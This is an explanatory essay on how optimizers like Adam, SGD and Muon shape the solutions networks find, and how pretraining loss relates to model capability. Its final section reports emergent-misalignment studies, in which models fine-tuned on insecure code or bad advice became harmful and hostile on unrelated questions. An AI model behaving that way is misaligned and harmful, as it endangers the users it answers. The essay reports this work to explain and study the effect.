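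In a second test, a small network trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair at the end, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it still recognized some earlier digits, and its activations for different digits overlapped less. This test did not include SGD.

Both tests are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe them as closer to thought experiments than to a method. The networks had one or two layers, handwritten digits are an easy task, and the stopping points were chosen using the test data. The tests are fair evidence that an optimizer can change what a network retains, but they give little indication of how much it does so in a large model.

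Pascanu and colleagues also describe how to build a preference into an optimizer deliberately. If each gradient is multiplied by a power of the weight's size, small weights hardly move, and the solution tends to be sparse. The diagonal linear network does this implicitly. When the two weights of a pair are equal, a small step changes their product by −2η times the product times the slope of the loss with respect to the product. A plain linear model that scaled its gradients this way would follow the same path to the same sparse solution. Pascanu and colleagues accept that changing the model and changing the optimizer are often interchangeable, but point out that someone fine-tuning a finished model can change only the optimizer.

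### When Adam generalizes worse than SGD

In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar methods often did worse than SGD on test data, even when they reached a lower training loss.

In the earlier linear regression example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5, Adam reaches a different solution from SGD because it moves both weights equally. Adam fits the answer exactly at (1.67, 1.67), while SGD finds the shortest exact fit, (1, 2). Wilson and colleagues constructed a case in which Adam's solution performs very badly. Each input has one feature equal to its answer, which is 1 or −1, and two features that are always 1. It also has features that no other input shares, one if the answer is 1 and five if it is −1.

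Suppose 60 of 100 training examples have the answer 1 and the other 40 have −1. With ε = 0, Adam gives every feature seen in training a weight of size ¼. The weight is negative if the feature appears only in a single example whose answer is −1, and positive otherwise. These weights fit the training set exactly, since 4 × ¼ = 1 and (−1 + 1 + 1 − 5) × ¼ = −1. On a new input, the unshared features have weights of zero, so the model predicts ¾ if the answer is 1 and ¼ if it is −1. It therefore classifies every new input as positive. SGD puts nearly all the weight on the feature that equals the answer, so the model it trains predicts 0.99 and −0.94.

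According to *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), until about 2018 practitioners mostly used SGD with momentum when they wanted the best accuracy on new images, and Adam for quick comparisons. Transformer language models changed this, because SGD seemed unable to train them at all.

### Why Adam wins on language

One early explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD on language was that language produces extreme gradients, which Adam handles better. Kunstner and colleagues tested this in 2023 by reducing the gradient noise until, with full batches, there was none. Adam's advantage grew as the noise decreased. In 2024 they proposed another cause, the many rare words in text. SGD lowered the loss on frequent words much faster than on rare ones, while Adam made steady progress on both.

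Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 when a certain rare word is the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the word makes up one token in 10,000. The weight's full-batch gradient is 0.0001, so gradient descent moves it 10,000 times more slowly than a weight whose gradient is 1 for every token. Full-batch Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so it moves both weights at the same speed. Most minibatches of 100 tokens contain no example of the word. With minibatches of that size, Adam's estimate of the gradient's typical size, √v̂, is about 0.001, ten times the average gradient, so Adam moves the weight at a tenth of its full-batch speed. With minibatches of a million tokens, Adam moves it at nearly its full-batch speed. This mechanism therefore gives Adam a larger advantage when minibatches are large.

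Srećković and colleagues looked for settings where SGD performs as well as Adam. They trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers. SGD matched Adam with 64 sequences of 512 tokens per minibatch and fell behind as the minibatch grew. For a fixed number of tokens, larger minibatches helped Adam up to a critical size, whereas SGD only got worse. With enough extra steps, SGD could catch up. They also trained a model with 1 billion weights for 850,000 steps on minibatches of 16 sequences, and SGD finished ahead of Adam. These results show that SGD can train a Transformer. They also count against the theory that Adam does better because of gradient noise, since the gap narrowed with smaller minibatches, which have noisier gradients. They are not a reason to train large models with SGD, because the 1-billion-weight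 run took five days and such small minibatches make poor use of parallel hardware.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, used text, images, DNA and molecules to test explanations for the gap between Adam and SGD. Rare words can't fully explain it, because SGD's final training loss was still about 11% worse than Adam's on human DNA, whose five symbols are almost equally common. The Transformer architecture doesn't fully explain it either, since SGD beat Adam by about 12% on a Transformer that classified images.

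Small changes in network design could change which optimizer reached the lower loss. On one set of images, SGD reached a 13% lower loss than Adam on ResNet-50, an older network. After three changes borrowed from newer designs (a different normalization, a smoother nonlinear function and a convolution that needs less computation), Adam was ahead by 12%. In most settings, SGD did better with small minibatches and Adam with large ones, and the crossover point depended on the data and the network. But Adam did better at every minibatch size on DNA data, and SGD still did better on ResNet-50 with 65,536 images per minibatch.

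These experiments mainly measure how low the training loss gets, while Wilson and colleagues studied performance on new data. Explaining why Adam trains language models faster does not establish whether its solutions are better.

### Adam's pull toward sharper regions

Minibatch size also affects the kind of solution Adam tends to find. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) extended the calculation of the implicit penalty caused by SGD's finite steps to optimizers that also use gradients from earlier steps.

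This happens because Adam's two averages lag behind the current gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient is growing as training moves into a steeper region. The average m still includes older, smaller gradients, which shortens the step. The average in the denominator, √v̂, includes them too, which lengthens the step. With the default β₁ and β₂, the denominator averages over more past gradients, so the net effect is to lengthen steps toward steeper regions. With large minibatches, this suggests setting β₁ and β₂ close together so that the two effects nearly cancel.

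With small minibatches, the theory predicts the reverse. Noise adds further terms, and a larger β₂ offsets the pull toward sharp regions, so the default settings make sense. The switch should happen at a batch size near the gradient noise scale. Cattaneo and Shigida found support for this in small language models that overfitted and in one larger training run that used its data only once. Their calculation keeps only the leading effects of the noise, and it uses sharpness as a stand-in for generalization, though sharpness is often a poor one.

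Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, measured another difference in curvature. They tracked the direction in which the loss curved most sharply in small networks trained on MNIST and on pictures of clothing. Under SGD, this direction gradually stabilized and involved nearly all of the roughly 100,000 weights. Under Adam, it kept changing, and about ten weights made up most of it. This difference did not hold when each update used the full training set. They did not test whether it affects accuracy.

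### What kind of solution Muon finds

Muon strengthens the weak patterns in a gradient, which can help or hurt. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares it with gradient descent on networks without nonlinear functions, trained from small weights. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and passes close to a saddle point before each one. A simplified Muon, with exact singular values and no momentum, learns all the patterns at once and avoids the saddles. This makes it fast, but it also skips the simpler solutions that gradient descent passes through.

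To see whether this matters, they trained a two-layer Transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. For example, steps of 3 from 1 give 1, 4, 7, 2. Then they tested it on steps of −2, which were not in its training data. With SGD, the network did nearly as well on −2 as on 2. With Muon, it did badly and seemed to have learned each step size more separately.

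Muon isn't always worse on such tests. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image at a position that gave away the digit, then tested the network on images without the pixel. SGD learned the strongest pattern first, which helped it beat Muon when the pixel was faint and that pattern was the digit's shape. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then learned the pixel first.

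Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable verdict on Muon using larger networks in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image networks on ImageNet and two language models with 124 and 354 million weights. On average, the networks trained with Muon did best on blurred or noisy pictures and on text with typing errors. They also adapted to new image tasks at least as well as networks trained with other optimizers, and to new language tasks better.

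Ruan and colleagues link this to effective rank, which measures how many directions the activations vary substantially in. If four directions carry equal shares of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one carries 97% and three carry 1% each, it is about 1.2. In the smaller language model, it averaged 16.0 across layers with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In one image network, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam.

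Pascanu and colleagues credited Shampoo's success to a lower effective rank, although Shampoo and Muon are closely related. Both findings may be right. A network that has to learn several tasks in turn may benefit from using little space for each, while a network that people will adapt to unknown tasks may benefit from a wide range of features. This is a guess, because nobody has tested both optimizers on both kinds of task.

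Ruan and colleagues gave every optimizer the same amount of training rather than training each to the same final loss, so Muon's networks could be more robust simply because they reached a lower loss. They also prove that, at equal loss, Muon separates the classes by a wider margin than Adam, but only for a one-layer model with idealized data.

### Perhaps a better optimizer is only a faster one

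The simplest view is that the best optimizer is the one that lowers the loss fastest, and that a solution's other good qualities follow from this. The case for this view is strongest for language models that see most of their text only once, because their training loss closely tracks the expected loss. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, offer some support from tiny networks that each draw one picture. They scored how many weights could change slightly without spoiling the picture, and the scores were higher for optimizers that reached a lower training loss. They attribute the higher scores to the better optimization itself.

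Muon trains faster than AdamW, but the advantage is smaller than its early promoters reported. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one carefully. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast, so many claims of a twofold speedup may reflect a weak baseline. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss. Muon and SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, were about 1.3 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights.

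Other studies disagree about whether the advantage shrinks with size. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2025 report that Muon matched AdamW using 52% of the computation in a much larger run. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that Muon needed 1.55 times less computation than AdamW to reach a fixed loss, and that the advantage was about the same at every scale tested. Because loss falls so slowly with computation, this corresponds to only about 2% lower loss for the same computation. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested at larger scale, with several billion weights and trillions of tokens, and found that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. Together, these studies make an advantage at large scale likely, though its size is uncertain.

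Muon's steps need more computation than AdamW's, so comparing the two at equal time can give different results from comparing them at equal data. Akhtar and colleagues trained two small language models and two small image networks on a single processor, after trying 23 settings for each optimizer. Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs that used equal data. At equal time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language by 3% to 7%, measured by the validation loss averaged over the run. Muon's optimizer steps took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW's. Picking a setting at random instead of using the best one also hurt Muon more than AdamW.

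These timings don't apply to large models, which use much larger minibatches, so the optimizer's share of the computation is small. NVIDIA, which sells the processors, reports that Muon slows training only very slightly on Kimi K2 and on a model with 30 billion weights.

Muon may also be better for the start of a run than for the end. In *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026), a two-layer network on MNIST quickly passed 90% test accuracy with Muon, but after about 400 steps Muon's loss kept swinging while Adam's continued to fall. Switching from Muon to Adam after 40 steps gave a lower training loss than Adam alone. Akhtar and colleagues found that using Muon for the whole run did better on all four of their tasks than switching from AdamW to Muon a quarter of the way through.

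Training speed does not always trade off against the kind of solution found. Networks trained with two different optimizers can reach the same loss on ordinary text or images and still differ on a step of −2 or on a task learned earlier, which their loss curves would not show. The evidence for such differences comes mostly from small networks and artificial tasks, while the evidence on speed includes models with billions of weights.

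### An agent that rewrites the optimizer

All these optimizers follow a rule fixed before training begins. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rule with an AI agent. The system, OPAL, came out in October 2026 and uses Claude Opus 5.5. The agent monitors measurements from a training run and rewrites the optimizer's code during the run. It can use a separate rule for each group of weights, and it can respond to a sudden jump in the loss or to overfitting. It carries nothing over from earlier runs.

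Bai and colleagues designed their agent for people who can afford only one full-scale training run and have no tuned recipe for their task. They tested it by training a small language model on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz, and on English with a quarter of the usual minibatch size. In these tests, the agent matched or beat the best of five recipes that others had tuned for the original English task. It also improved on the official recipes of two image generators.

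In a test on Amharic text, the agent helped much less once the learning rate had been tuned. The standard recipe ended at 83.48 bits per sentence on held-out text, where lower is better, and the agent, starting from that recipe, reached 81.11. A search over learning rates then found a fixed recipe that did better than the agent, at 80.89. Starting from this tuned recipe, the agent reached 80.73. It therefore gained almost 3% over the untuned recipe but only 0.2% over the tuned one, which is small enough that it could be chance variation between runs.

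## What a good optimum means for large language models

Developers can compare optimizers for language models by loss alone because the models train on most of their text only once and have little chance to overfit it. But a low loss doesn't determine how the finished model will behave. After pretraining, the long first stage on web pages, books and code, fine-tuning adjusts the weights on a much smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass some check, such as a correct answer to a math problem.

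### Reading every text once

The loss on a minibatch of fresh text is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, just as its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. If w_k are the weights before step k and z_k is the fresh minibatch, then

E[ℓ(w_k; z_k) | w_k] = R(w_k)

Developers therefore need no test set to see the expected loss fall, provided they measure the loss on each minibatch before the step.

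The loss on a new example is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss only if it is measured before the optimizer steps on that example. For the one-weight loss ½(w − y)², with y drawn from a source with mean 0 and variance 4, the loss on a new example at w = 0 averages 2, which is also the expected loss. A step with η = 0.1 moves w to 0.1y. The loss on that same example then averages 1.62, while the expected loss rises slightly to 2.02. A generalization gap therefore appears as soon as the optimizer has used an example, but it distorts the measured loss only if the example is used again.

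With an unlimited supply of fresh text, training for longer and training on more data are the same thing. Estimation error and optimization error then shrink together, and computation sets the limit. The loss falls along a power law as model size, data and computation grow, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted such a law in 2022 for a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

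L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is roughly the unpredictability of text itself, the second shrinks with a larger network, and the third shrinks with more training tokens. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling the tokens lowers the loss by only 0.03.

Some of the text a model trains on repeats earlier text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* uses a widely used pool of web text that has 24 trillion tokens and still contains many near-duplicates. If the model has already trained on a copy of a page, its loss on that page is lower than it would be on new text.

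### Fresh images against reused ones

One-pass training may also help explain networks that reuse their data. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained each image network twice, with the same minibatch size, learning-rate schedule and number of steps. One copy reused a fixed training set, and the other got fresh images at every step. They asked how much the test errors of the two copies differed.

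CIFAR-10 has far too few images for this, so they generated 6 million similar ones with an image model and labeled them with an accurate classifier. The first copy trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, and the second trained once on 5 million images. They stopped both when the first copy's training error reached 1%, because after that the first copy hardly changes while the second keeps improving.

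The two copies ended with very similar test results across three learning rates and architectures ranging from fully connected networks to modern convolutional ones. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the results were often within 3% of each other. A test on real photographs of hunting dogs and birds compared 120 epochs on 10,000 pictures with fewer than 8 epochs on 155,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the average probability that each network gave to wrong answers instead of counting its mistakes. Suppose 70% of people would label a blurry picture a cat and 30% a dog. A network trained on endless fresh data always answers "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time. A network that has memorized noisy labels answers like a randomly chosen person and is wrong 42% of the time. The first network also gives wrong answers an average probability of 42%, so this measure removes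 a difference unrelated to how much each network has learned.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a fully connected network that can represent all the same functions. Both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. The usual explanation is that SGD's implicit bias leads the convolutional network to a better minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest instead that it learns faster on fresh data, and that a network trained on reused data roughly follows its fresh-data counterpart until it has fitted the training set. If so, explaining why a network learns quickly on fresh data could also explain why it generalizes well.

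This can't be true in general. In the convex example with random bits, a weight that no training example tests stays at 1 however long training reuses the same data. With fresh examples, half of all steps multiply that weight by 0.9, so its average falls below 0.01 after 100 steps. The experiments are good evidence that standard image networks behave differently from this example, but they cover only image classification, mostly with synthetic images.

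### When the text runs out

Fresh text is limited, especially in smaller languages and specialized subjects. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 language models on repeated data. They found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes soon added little. In their fitted formula, U tokens read once and then repeated r more times are worth

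U + 15.4·U·(1 − e^(−r/15.4))

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of new text, ten are worth 7.8, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

Yan and colleagues proved in 2025 that in linear regression the first few passes help nearly as much as fresh data, and that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. They found support for this in language models too, so the limit of four passes depends on how much text there is.

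How much a model gains from repeated data also depends on the kind of model. Most language models predict each token from the ones before it, whereas a diffusion language model fills in randomly hidden tokens. Hiding different tokens on each pass gives the model a new task from the same text, much as random cropping does with images. In 2025 Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, and it overtook an ordinary model trained under matched conditions. They also found that benchmark results did not always worsen when the loss on held-out text rose. Repeated data therefore weakens the link between training loss and expected loss, and sometimes between expected loss and useful performance.

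### What the developers' loss curves show

For years the companies that train the largest models rarely published their pretraining losses. In November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's record of these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it, because a model that predicts text better can store it in fewer bits.

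The measure is log-perplexity, the average cross-entropy loss per token. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results. If three correct tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the log-perplexity is 1.39.

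OpenAI's loss figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These losses correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token of 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at 0.76.

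The decline has been uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) puts the ratio between about four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies use different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

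An acceleration is surprising under a power law, because each doubling of computation removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, and steady doubling should therefore give smaller and smaller drops. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and more computation took effect almost together.

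Some of the change may come from the measurement. The held-out data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. He doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact but considers it possible. Newer models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular.

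### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI's curve barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later models could do far more. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the move to models that reason at length before answering. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

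*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point for Anthropic, that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much this matters for 19 reasoning models with public weights. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its log-perplexity before the later training stages. When two models have the same log-perplexity but were released a year apart, the newer one scores 6.9 points higher on average. The best public-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement is possible without any fall in loss. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or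 other text, which makes the worry about code less serious. The result may not hold for the most advanced models, whose weights are private.

Ivanov also gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text with a Z in it, but could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. A model with low loss can also be bad at a particular task, since the loss averages over all tokens and most of them are irrelevant to that task.

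### Choosing the text that defines the loss

The developer of a language model chooses the source of data that defines the expected loss R, so a different mixture of text gives a different R with different optima. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public model recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in the models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiment used benchmark scores because models trained on different text can't be compared by their loss on one fixed dataset. The runs were small, up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

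*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method, BETR, that makes the choice of text explicit:

1. Convert the training questions of some benchmarks, and a sample of 10 million web documents, into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together.
2. Let every question rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
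3. Train a fast classifier to predict which documents score in the top 10%, and use it to filter the whole collection.

In a comparison of more than 500 models, training on text selected this way took 2.1 times less computation than training on text from a strong existing filter, and 4.7 times less than training on unfiltered text, to reach the same benchmark accuracy. It improved results on 9 of the 10 tasks.

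Models trained on text chosen for the ten test benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability. Models trained on text chosen for 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat models trained on text from the existing filter on the original ten. So a model with a low expected loss can be a specialist or a generalist, depending on whether that loss is measured on text matched to particular tasks or on varied text.

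The best filter also depends on the size of the training run. Small models trained with 10²⁰ operations did best on the top 3% of documents, while larger ones trained with 10²³ did best on the top 30%. A small model has too little capacity and training time to benefit from all the documents, and a larger one would run out of useful things to learn from the top 3%.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

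A pretrained model with lower loss on the same text may be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction fine-tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to the weights becoming more sensitive to many kinds of change, including fine-tuning.

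Sensitivity can grow as the loss falls in a model made of two copies of the two-weight network. The target for the product of the weights is 1 in the first pair and 0.25 in the second, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent starting from small weights learns the larger target first. An early checkpoint has weights of about (1, 1) and (0, 0) and a loss of 0.031. Longer training moves the second pair to (0.5, 0.5) and reduces the loss to zero.

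We can crudely imitate fine-tuning by adding random noise with standard deviation s to every weight. In the early checkpoint, noise in one weight of the second pair has little effect because the other weight in the pair is zero. In the later checkpoint, the same noise adds an extra 0.25s² to the average loss. When s is above 0.35, the early checkpoint has the lower loss.

The sensitivity that Springer and colleagues describe resembles sharpness, which many researchers have used to predict test loss, but here it matters because fine-tuning will change the weights. The evidence of harm is a performance drop of a few percent in a small model, and a developer can respond by fine-tuning several checkpoints and keeping the best result. Still, the weights with the lowest pretraining loss are not necessarily the ones to keep.

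### Equal scores, different behaviour

Networks trained in the same way can also get nearly the same test score but behave differently on inputs that the test leaves out. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in 2020 by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

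On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. When the second sentence of a training pair used only words from the first, it usually did follow, so a copy that checked for shared words and a copy that used word order could score about the same on the training data.

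D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification, also in 2020. They trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on normal test images, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated images. They found similar differences among networks that detect eye disease when the pictures came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

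The 50 BERT copies in Andriushchenko and colleagues' later study of sharpness also differed widely on such pairs. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and tested them on sequences longer than any in training. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sequences well and one that failed.

A larger test set from the same source wouldn't distinguish these copies, because they would still get almost the same score. To tell them apart, we need examples where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, and someone has to think of the shortcut first.

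### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning can expose a more worrying difference between solutions that fit the same data. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set of them. They called this emergent misalignment. Fitting the data didn't require this behavior, since a model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved normally would also have fitted the examples.

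Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study later that year. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion weights, and even when fine-tuning could only add the product of one column and one row of numbers to a single weight matrix.

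In follow-up work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why the model learns to be harmful in general rather than only in medicine. They first showed that the narrow solution exists by adding a penalty to the loss for any change in the model's predictions on prompts outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere.

The general solution reached a lower training loss than the other solution for a weight change of the same size, and it was more robust to perturbation. Its direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made it an important feature.

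The earlier linear regression example with input (1, 2) roughly shows why size matters. Suppose the first feature means "bad medical advice", the second means "harmful in general", and fine-tuning has to raise the output by 5. Gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits, which adds 1 to the first weight and 2 to the second. Because pretraining made the general feature stronger, it supplies 4 of the 5 units, and it also raises the output on prompts that have nothing to do with medicine. Using only the medical feature would mean adding 5 to its weight, a change more than twice as large.

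This comparison leaves out most of what happens in a real model, and the experiments cover only a few kinds of harmful data. But the experiments are direct evidence that the easiest solution to reach can be the wrong one, and that training loss favours it. The penalty that leads to the narrow solution needs examples from outside medicine, because the medical examples don't show how the model should behave elsewhere.
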